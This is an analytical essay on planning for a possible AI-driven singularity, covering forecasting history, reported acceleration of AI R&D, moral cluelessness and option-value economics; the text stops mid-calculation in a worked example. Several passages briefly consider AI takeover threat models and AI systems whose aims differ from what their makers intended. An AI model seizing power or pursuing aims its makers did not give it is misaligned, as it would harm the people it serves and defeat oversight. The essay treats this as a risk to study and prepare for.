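# Preparing for a singularity-scale transition: planning under radical uncertainty, and what apathy and panic show

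## What a singularity-scale transition is, and what preparing for it would mean

In a singularity-scale transition, artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human ability would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and much faster. Some AI researchers expect this within a few years, some expect it no earlier than the middle of the century, and some doubt it will happen at all. The idea goes back to a statistician's 1965 article and a mathematician's 1993 conference paper. People now use the word "singularity" for at least three different claims.

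### Good, Vinge and the meanings of "singularity"

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000. He also believed that human survival depended on building it early, and he declined to guess on what principles its successors would work.

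Good got the date wrong, but his argument didn't depend on it. The argument has a bigger gap, because it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Each generation's improvements might be harder to make than the last, and then the gains would shrink instead of compounding.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that people now often call Good's explosion "the singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word more broadly. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, through computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology, and he called this event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but Vinge read him as referring to ordinary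 technical progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated the claims in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each claim has a modest form and a strong form.

| Claim | Modest form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions, AI included. |
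| Self-improving AI | Minds that can improve minds close a loop, in which each gain helps to produce the next. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process. |
| A limit to prediction | Minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything before. | Nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, so the future after its arrival is wholly unpredictable. |

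The modest forms support one another, but the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 has to assume that people can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive, and that those minds will not speed the trends up.

The difference matters for preparation. If progress follows smooth curves, a planner can read dates off a chart. If AI improves itself explosively, most of the useful work has to come before the explosion starts. If nothing beyond a certain point is foreseeable, it is hard to see what one would be preparing for. Vinge claimed there was such a limit to prediction, but he still thought people could influence the event's initial conditions, where small actions could have large effects. He thought competition between countries and companies made the event itself unstoppable, and he admitted that it may not be clear which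 actions are the right ones.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a century of technological progress in ten years, or roughly a tenfold speed-up. This is a good working case, and more useful to a planner than talk of a "new reality", because one can check what such a pace would do to familiar events.

If everything that scientists, engineers and political thinkers produced between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. If political events had sped up too, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours, with 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who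 took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the trouble is that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. To show this, they restate the thought experiment so that the century keeps its normal length and all its inventions, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

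Their argument that this could really happen concerns the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The thinking work that AI systems do grows, by their estimate, more than 500 times faster. While AI supplies a negligible part of the total, this hardly shows. If AI's share of all research effort is *s*, the growth rate of the whole is

*g* = (1 − *s*) × *g*(human) + *s* × *g*(AI).

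Suppose human effort grows by 5 per cent a year and AI effort grows 500 times as fast, by 2,500 per cent. Total effort then grows by about 30 per cent a year when AI makes up 1 per cent of it, and by about 1,250 per cent when AI makes up half. The acceleration therefore comes late and abruptly, when AI's contribution begins to rival the human one.

The estimate is based on several trends. The computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements after the main training add perhaps another threefold, though this is an informal guess by the AI company Anthropic. These figures are uncertain. For 2022 to 2024 alone, the 90 per cent confidence interval for yearly growth in training compute runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

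More research effort also may not produce proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They still think a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade is likely. A reader who gives more weight to slow experiments will expect a less dramatic transition, with progress more uneven across fields.

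### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI companies now report that their own systems do a growing part of AI research. Anthropic said Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026). *Research acceleration* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reports that the company's coding agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) succeeded in October at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them, and OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

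Both companies are measuring themselves, and a company can automate many tasks without speeding up its overall progress much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides outside evidence on whether progress has sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores is 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent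 of it, but calls this figure very uncertain.

This is the best sign so far that Good's loop has begun, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline number. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. One year at one company does not establish a sustained doubling across the field. Faster improvement in AI models is also not the same as a matching speed-up in medicine or engineering, which the century-in-a-decade picture requires.

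METR also understands that AI cannot yet make large, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told it of "signs of life" in that direction, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

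Forecasts of when AI will match people at most or all tasks still differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, surveyed these forecasts early in 2026. Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers directed and checked it. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power pointed to the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

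The same researchers gave 2116 as their median date for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap makes sense, because employers take time to adopt a technology after it is invented. But Sarma and colleagues also found that rewording a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that many respondents hold no firm view. Estimates by all the main methods have been moving earlier, and METR's findings have led some people to expect even earlier dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he grants that the estimates could be wrong or that the process could hit bottlenecks.

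### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

People can be ignorant of the future in quite different ways. A couple who buy a house in 1950 are an ordinary example.

A house fire is a known risk. Insurers have records of fires in thousands of similar houses, so they can work out a probability and charge a premium.

The couple also wonder what their street will be like in thirty years. The nearby factory may close, a motorway may cut the street in half, or the town may thrive. They can list such outcomes, but the estate agent, the neighbours and the town planner disagree about how likely each one is, and even about what makes a street prosper. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of events.

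Meanwhile radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, is seeping from the ground into the cellar. In 1950 hardly anyone thought of radon as a danger in ordinary homes, and the possibility has never occurred to the couple. This is unawareness, which differs from judging a danger unlikely because the couple give it no probability at all.

There is no record of earlier singularity-scale transitions from which to estimate how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. Part of the disagreement over dates comes from rival definitions, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

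A singularity-scale transition would presumably also bring dangers that nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse include "unknown unknowns" in their list of challenges, alongside named ones such as new weapons and the seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable AI. Deep uncertainty may narrow as evidence comes in, but unawareness is harder to deal with, because carefully weighing the listed outcomes won't reveal one that is missing.

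### Preparation, apathy and panic

Preparation means acting before an event to make it less likely, limit its harm or improve the response to it. The couple can prepare for a fire without knowing when one might start. Sound wiring makes a fire less likely, a fire door slows its spread, and an agreed meeting place helps everyone get out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals for AI fit the same definition. Spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries is meant to make an extreme concentration of power less likely. Building AI tools for negotiation and advice now would improve decisions later, when there is less time to make them. Calling these measures preparation does not mean they would work.

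Apathy means little concern or little action in the face of a serious warning. Concern and action need to be distinguished, because people often show one without the other. A survey that asks only about worry would misjudge both a homeowner who worries about fire but never buys an extinguisher and one who never thinks about fire but owns extinguishers because the insurer required them.

People panic when, out of fear, they flee or grab things with no regard for others and against their own interest. A man escaping a burning house is panicking if he shoves his children aside and, in his hurry, jams the only door. Fear and running are not panic in themselves, since a frightened family that hurries out of the house is acting sensibly.

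## What can be known before the transition

People can know a good deal about an event without knowing its details. This weakens the argument, made by some, that preparing for a singularity-scale transition is pointless because nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do. The record of AI forecasts, however, gives little reason to trust anyone's predicted year for the transition. Philosophers have also raised the deeper worry that even if we could foresee the next few decades well, we might have no idea whether our actions do more good than harm in the very long run.

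### The argument from unpredictability

Vinge was already worried about prediction ten years before his conference paper. In a 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*, which the futurist David Wood quotes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he wrote of "a stone wall set across any clear view of our future". As an argument against preparing, the thought runs as follows:

1. After the transition, minds much smarter than ours will decide what happens, and we cannot foresee what they will do.
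2. Nobody can plan for what they cannot foresee.
3. So planning for the transition is idle.

Vinge didn't accept this conclusion, since he thought people could still influence how the event begins, but the argument has some force. The first premise has to mean that no amount of study would help, because only a mind as good as the smarter ones could grasp what they were doing. Vinge compared our position to that of a goldfish trying to understand people. Ordinary ignorance wouldn't be enough to support the argument, because it rarely stops anyone from planning. Oil companies, for example, make plans without knowing next year's oil price.

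Critics who answered Vinge in the late 1990s found the goldfish comparison misleading. Goldfish don't understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and often follow the general idea of something they could never have worked out themselves. There may still be ideas that no human could follow, but the fact that machines are smarter isn't enough to show that most of their ideas will be like that.

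People can also predict results without predicting the steps that lead to them. When a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, she can't foresee the grandmaster's moves (if she could, she would play equally well), but she can be almost certain that she will lose, because she knows the grandmaster is trying to win. If she didn't know her opponent's aim, she couldn't predict the result. Some of Vinge's critics argued similarly that if an AI's makers choose its aims, anyone who knows those aims knows something about the world it will bring about. This argument depends on the makers being able to give an AI the aims they intend, and researchers disagree about how well they can do that.

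So the first premise is partly right. We plausibly can't foresee the details of what much smarter minds would do, and we may not know their aims. But the second premise is false if "foresee" means foreseeing details, since a family can buy fire insurance without knowing which room will burn. It is true only if "foresee" means knowing anything at all that bears on whether an action would help, and the first premise gives no reason to think we are that ignorant.

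In a related reply, Wood imagines a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, which is random. We can be certain that the explosion will be devastating and that an anguished public argument will follow, even though we can't predict when the bomb will go off or how legislators will respond. Wood thinks we can likewise treat superintelligent AI as an urgent matter and expect it to change the world profoundly, without knowing what the changes will be.

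The comparison shows that we can predict a change's size and urgency without predicting its details. It doesn't show that the size of an AI transition is predictable. Nobody has observed a superintelligence as people have observed nuclear explosions, so predictions of the transition's size have to rest on arguments about intelligence and technology. Knowing that a change will be large also isn't enough to work out which actions would improve it. Wood quotes an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a rock balanced on a mountainside, where a tiny push decides which valley it falls into. Wood takes this as a reason to act early, but a push is useful only to someone who can tell which valley is better.

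### What people can know without the details

Physics and mathematics set limits on what any mind can do. As far as anyone knows, nothing can send a signal faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. People can sometimes discover such limits long before the technology they apply to exists. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts they had known since the 1920s.

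An AI would also face economic limits. However clever it is, it needs chips and electricity, as well as laboratory equipment to run experiments. It has to buy these things from people, persuade people to hand them over, or take them. Companies used computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, partly because they had to reorganise their work first. These frictions would probably slow the early part of a transition, though a sufficiently capable AI might find ways around many of them.

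A theoretical limit on intelligence can rule out less than it seems to. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) discusses a mathematical argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. This leaves open the possibility that a program could outperform every human in every situation a human would ever meet, which is all that most people mean by superhuman AI. We can likewise infer very little from physical limits about what governments or families will look like.

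Armstrong and Sotala also point out that forecasts needn't contain dates. They count as a prediction anything that narrows down what we should expect, including claims of the form "if X happens, then Y will follow". One of their examples is the claim that if someone builds a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, ordinary people will face mass unemployment. A government can examine this claim now, and ask what it would do about unemployment, without any view on when such an AI will exist. Economists might dispute the claim by arguing that people would find new jobs, or that owners of AI would share their gains, but people can look for evidence on both points.

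Planners can sometimes work out the order in which problems will arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people could use AI to seize power before AI systems could seize it on their own, because a takeover is easier when the AI has willing human helpers who already hold some power. The argument depends on relative difficulty, so it doesn't need a date for either event. It could still be wrong if, for example, companies guarded carefully against ambitious humans but left their AI systems almost unsupervised.

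Planners can also judge which choices will be hard to reverse, and so deserve extra care, by asking who would need to agree to undo them. A parliament can repeal a subsidy next year, but the treaty that governs outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and anyone who wants to amend it has to persuade many governments. A group that took control of a country with the help of AI would be even harder to dislodge because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, it would also control the more powerful AI that came later.

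### What a planner could have done in 1925

One way to test what can be known before a transition is to imagine a century's progress happening between 1925 and 1935. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the world could have prepared in some ways, but that many of the major challenges and ideas were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone trying hard. The history of the period helps show which challenges and ideas people could have foreseen.

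Some dangers were larger versions of ones that people already knew. Armies had used poison gas in the First World War, and in June 1925 governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol against its use. They extended the ban to "bacteriological" weapons, which hardly anyone had tried. The negotiators recognized a real danger without knowing anything about the structure of DNA or genetic engineering. Their ban covered the use of these weapons but not their production, and Italy, which had accepted it, used gas in Ethiopia ten years later. Despite these weaknesses, the protocol set a precedent that later governments built on.

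A planner in 1925 knew about air raids and bank runs. Lawyers had drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. The United States introduced national deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, but the idea did not require the science of the 1930s.

Preparing in time would have been harder than spotting the danger. The Geneva protocol came into force in February 1928, a little over three years after the start of 1925. If technology and war had moved ten times as fast while diplomats worked at their usual speed, the events of 1956 would have been happening by then. The Second World War would have ended a year earlier, and both superpowers would have tested hydrogen bombs. A planner who expected such a decade would have had good reason to start negotiating before it began.

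The atomic bomb was only partly foreseeable. Physicists in 1925 knew that radioactive atoms contain a great deal of energy, and H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914. So a planner could have reasoned that if anyone learned to release this energy quickly, a single aeroplane could destroy a city. But physicists didn't discover the neutron until 1932, or nuclear fission until the end of 1938. Before then, nobody could have known that uranium was the material to guard, or how an inspector could recognise a bomb factory. The planner therefore couldn't have written a treaty on enriching uranium, but could have set up a body to watch the physics and warn governments.

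Other developments were impossible to foresee in 1925. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, and Alan Turing's theory of what machines can compute was eleven years away. Nobody could have worried about software flaws in a power grid or the effects of social media on elections. At most, a planner could have strengthened institutions that would help with almost any surprise, such as universities, a free press and courts that could apply old principles to new cases.

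Planners can foresee a change in moral or political ideas and still misjudge whether it is good. Independence movements were active in India and Egypt in 1925, so an official in London could see that the empire might break up. He would probably have regarded this as a danger to prevent, and better foresight would have helped him hold on to the colonies for longer. A planner today may also have values that people will later regard as badly mistaken, which is a reason to avoid irreversible plans.

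All of these examples look easier in hindsight than they were, because we remember the warnings that came true and can pick out the sentence in a novel that turned out to matter. By the end of 1938 the British government had also given out tens of millions of gas masks to protect people from gas attacks that never came. The masks may have helped to deter an attack, or the money might have done more good elsewhere. Even so, the examples show that some preparations would have been useful even if people didn't know most of what the coming century would bring.

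### The record of AI forecasts

People have been predicting since the 1950s when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave or implied a date. These dates differed considerably, and were most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The two researchers reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

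That last finding came from a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have read this as a list of experts, and they agreed with Grace about the error. Several people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons for one prediction but not for another. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

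| Who made the prediction | Share expecting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although the data are sparse. Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026 without the correction, so readers will probably keep seeing it.

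The correction doesn't make the experts reliable. People who expect AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, and bold early dates are more likely to get published. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's post, thinks these are the only biases that could plausibly be large. It judges AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds, but still potentially fairly informative. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) looked closely at five well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

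Forecasters can show more skill on narrow questions with near dates. *AI forecasting two years in*, by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, describes forecasts he commissioned in 2021 of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests. The best system in 2021 solved about 7 per cent of them, and forecasters expected 52 per cent by 2025, which some readers thought wildly optimistic. A Google model reached 50.3 per cent by the end of June 2022, three years earlier.

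Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on the MATH benchmark was much faster than predicted. The contest's software may have caused some of the error. One forecaster commented on *AI forecasting one year in* that the site limited how wide a range people could give, so their forecasts may have looked more confident than they were. But he thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his range anyway.

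Later forecasts were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7 per cent. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. But they underestimated the results on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent, and on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

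People can forecast AI test scores a year ahead with some success, but that doesn't mean they can predict when a singularity-scale transition would happen. Sarma and colleagues note that skill at forecasting short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to ability, because companies train their systems with the tests in mind and the questions sometimes leak into the training data.

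Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people commonly use to judge where AI is heading:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more ability. |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational. |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the people surveyed are not representative. |
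| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break when methods change. |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the answer a lot. |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast companies will adopt AI. |

These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. The third "high" seems generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models have moved together, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. But as Sarma and colleagues themselves say, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may be making the same mistake. The growth of computing power and investment is easier to check, but a planner can conclude from it only that companies are making a very large effort.

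Forecasts can also change what happens. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry then built its technology plans around this trend, known as "Moore's law". Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace. Forecasts of powerful AI may work in the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may bring the technology forward, while pessimistic ones may make governments complacent.

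A public warning that a transition is close may lead governments to prepare, but it may also lead investors to fund a faster one. If people respond to a forecast of disaster by preventing the disaster, the forecast will look mistaken afterwards. Forecasters therefore have to consider the effects of publishing a date as well as its accuracy.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Some philosophers think that even if planners could predict the next thirty years quite well, they would still have no idea which actions are best overall. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. It looks like a good deed, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Nearly everything we do affects which people meet and have children, and so who exists in later centuries, which means the consequences we can foresee are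 a tiny part of the total.

Lenman was arguing against the view that an action is right because of its total consequences. He didn't conclude that people should stop doing good deeds. The bandit in his example had an excellent reason to spare the woman, because killing her would have been a terrible thing to do to her.

Those who do care about total consequences can reply that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing someone might lead to a tyrant being born in two thousand years, but so might killing her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for cases that really are symmetrical, such as helping an old lady across the road, but thinks other cases are harder. Suppose a charity saves children's lives by preventing malaria. This affects population size, and there are serious reasons to think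 a larger population would be good in the long run and serious reasons to think it would be bad. These reasons don't cancel out just because we don't know how to weigh them. Greaves calls this predicament complex cluelessness.

Andreas Mogensen discusses cases of this kind in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). If our evidence doesn't support a precise probability, we might represent our beliefs by a range of probabilities, and prefer one action to another only if it does better across the entire range. The long-run effects of charity are so uncertain that the range is very wide. Mogensen concludes that it may therefore be permissible, even for someone who cares about everyone equally, to give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents deaths from malaria.

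Unawareness of some possibilities makes planning even harder. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), examine how a reasonable person could allow for possibilities she has never thought of. She can suspect that her list of outcomes is incomplete and add an entry for "something else". But she then has to decide how likely this entry is, and how good or bad, while knowing almost nothing about what it contains.

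A simple formula shows when this matters. Let *K* be the expected benefit of some preparation across all the outcomes a planner has thought of. Let *u* be the probability that something else happens, and *d* the benefit of the preparation in that case, which is negative if it does harm. The total expected benefit is then

*K* + *u* × *d*.

Suppose a town's stock of emergency food and medicine would save 10 lives in expectation across the outcomes its council has considered, and there is a 10 per cent chance of something else happening. The stock would do more harm than good overall only if it caused more than 100 deaths in the unforeseen case, and it is hard to see how it could. But if a preparation affects who controls advanced AI, and perhaps the whole future of civilisation, then *d*, its effect in the unforeseen case, could be astronomically large in either direction. It would then be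 unsafe to ignore that case even if its probability, *u*, were small.

In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, including everyone in the distant future, can't say whether one strategy is better in expectation than another, because they are unaware of so many possible consequences and understand the others so roughly. This applies to efforts to reduce the risks of AI, and even to preventing human extinction. Extinction is permanent, so its effects don't fade with time, but whether humanity's survival is good overall depends on what our descendants do with the universe, and they might fill it with suffering as well as happiness.

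One reply is that past planners have succeeded despite being unaware of a great deal. But they succeeded over years or decades. No one has been able to check whether any action made the next million years better, so the record offers little help with DiGiovanni's question. Another proposal is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. This fits how most people behave, but it needs some defence, because the consequences set aside may be the ones that matter most.

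I think the better reply is that most preparation doesn't depend on claims about the next million years. A health minister who plans for an engineered pandemic is trying to protect people alive now. She would have a duty to them even if she were completely clueless about the distant future. Cluelessness gives her no reason to do nothing, because doing nothing has unforeseeable effects too. People who support preparation only because they believe it improves the very long run have a much weaker case and should be far less confident than they often are.

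Cluelessness can also affect nearer decisions, because a measure can have strong effects in opposite directions within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging all work on advanced AI into a single project. This might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make it easier for a few people to take control. A planner who can't tell which effect is larger is clueless in the way Greaves describes, even if she cares only about the next decade. Stocks of medicine and backup power for hospitals don't usually raise this problem, because it is much easier to see how they would help than how they would do comparable harm.

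## When it pays to wait and when it pays to act early

A planner who accepts that some preparations are worthwhile still has to decide when to make them. She will know more about AI next year, so anything she builds or forbids now may turn out to be a mistake. But some preparations take years, and the transition may arrive before she finishes learning about it. Whether she should wait depends mostly on what she would learn in the meantime and what nobody could undo afterwards.

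### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s, with land as their main example. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards. Their model has two periods, and the uncertainty ends at the start of the second.

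Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine in a valley would earn 15 this decade and 50 in the next. The untouched valley would earn nothing this decade. In the next, it has an equal chance of being worth 100 or 10, depending on whether a rare plant there proves useful in medicine. An analyst who works with averages would value the untouched valley at 55 and the mine at 65, and recommend the mine.

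The analyst has overlooked that the owner can wait and see. If the plant proves useful, she keeps the valley and gets 100. If it doesn't, she opens the mine then and earns 50. On average this gives her 75, which beats the mine's 65. The difference between 75 and the analyst's 55 is the option value, which is what she gains by keeping the choice open until she knows more. If *D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of developing the valley and of preserving it, then

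option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Option value is never negative, because an owner who chooses after seeing the facts can always make the choice she would have made without them.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other analysts replaced uncertain benefits with their averages. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this habit leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the decision-maker doesn't mind risk. His example was a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests.

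Waiting has value here only because the owner can learn more about the plant in the meantime, as Fisher points out. She also has to be able to learn it without opening the mine. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning", because the information arrives whatever she does. But some information comes only to people who act. A government that wants to know whether inspectors can find dangerous abilities in an AI model has to train some inspectors and let them try. A small early step can then be worth taking for the information it provides, even if a large one isn't.

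The result also holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to open a mine. When people can choose how much to invest, uncertainty doesn't always favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people strongly prefer to spread benefits evenly over time.

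### When both mistakes are hard to undo

In the valley, only the mine is irreversible, so the owner loses little by waiting. Preparing for AI is harder because acting early and waiting can both lead to irreversible mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. The usual example of an irreversible cost is money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

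Option value can favour either waiting or acting early, depending on which mistake would be harder to correct. One reason to wait is that a safety researcher who spends ten years on the wrong problem can't get the years back. Another is that although a parliament can repeal a licensing rule, the companies that the rule favoured may have bought their rivals by then, and they will lobby to keep it. One reason to act early is that once a company has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

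AI, unlike the valley, also keeps changing while a government decides what to do. Companies train new models, customers come to depend on them, and investors make investments in data centres that they will want to protect. Waiting may therefore close off the options it was meant to keep open.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, people can easily change its course but can't tell which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, whose members thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could do something about the dust, but it had no way of knowing how thoroughly cars would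 reshape towns. Later governments did know, but they had to deal with towns that no longer worked without cars.

Collingridge's dilemma is easy to overstate. Governments did make cars safer and take the lead out of petrol, although it took decades. How much people know about a technology early on also varies, as the Geneva ban on germ weapons shows. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

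The first International AI Safety Report (2025) called the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for proof, it may come in the form of a disaster. Waiting for experts to agree has the same drawback because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, they may keep disagreeing until events settle the question.

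In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares ministers who wait with a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano. Experts tell the mayor there is a 20 per cent chance of an eruption next year. They also find it credible that nothing will happen, but this doesn't entitle him to carry on as if nothing will. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will very probably remain until the events arrive, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists "treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" as a common mistake.

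The volcano example shows why uncertainty doesn't justify complacency, but it doesn't show that the mayor should evacuate the town today. Whether to evacuate now depends on how much expense and disruption it would cause, how much warning people will have before an eruption, and how quickly they can leave.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A government thinks a harmful transition will come with probability *p* = 0.2. If it comes and nobody has prepared, the loss is 100. Preparing early costs *c* = 10 and avoids *b* = 60 of that loss. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the transition is coming and can still prepare at the same cost, but late preparation is only a fraction *q* as effective.

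If the government acts now, it pays 10 whatever happens, and one time in five it also suffers the remaining loss of 40. Its expected cost is

*c* + *p*(100 − *b*) = 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18.

If it waits, it pays nothing unless the transition comes. In that case it pays for the preparation and suffers whatever loss the late preparation fails to avoid. Its expected cost is

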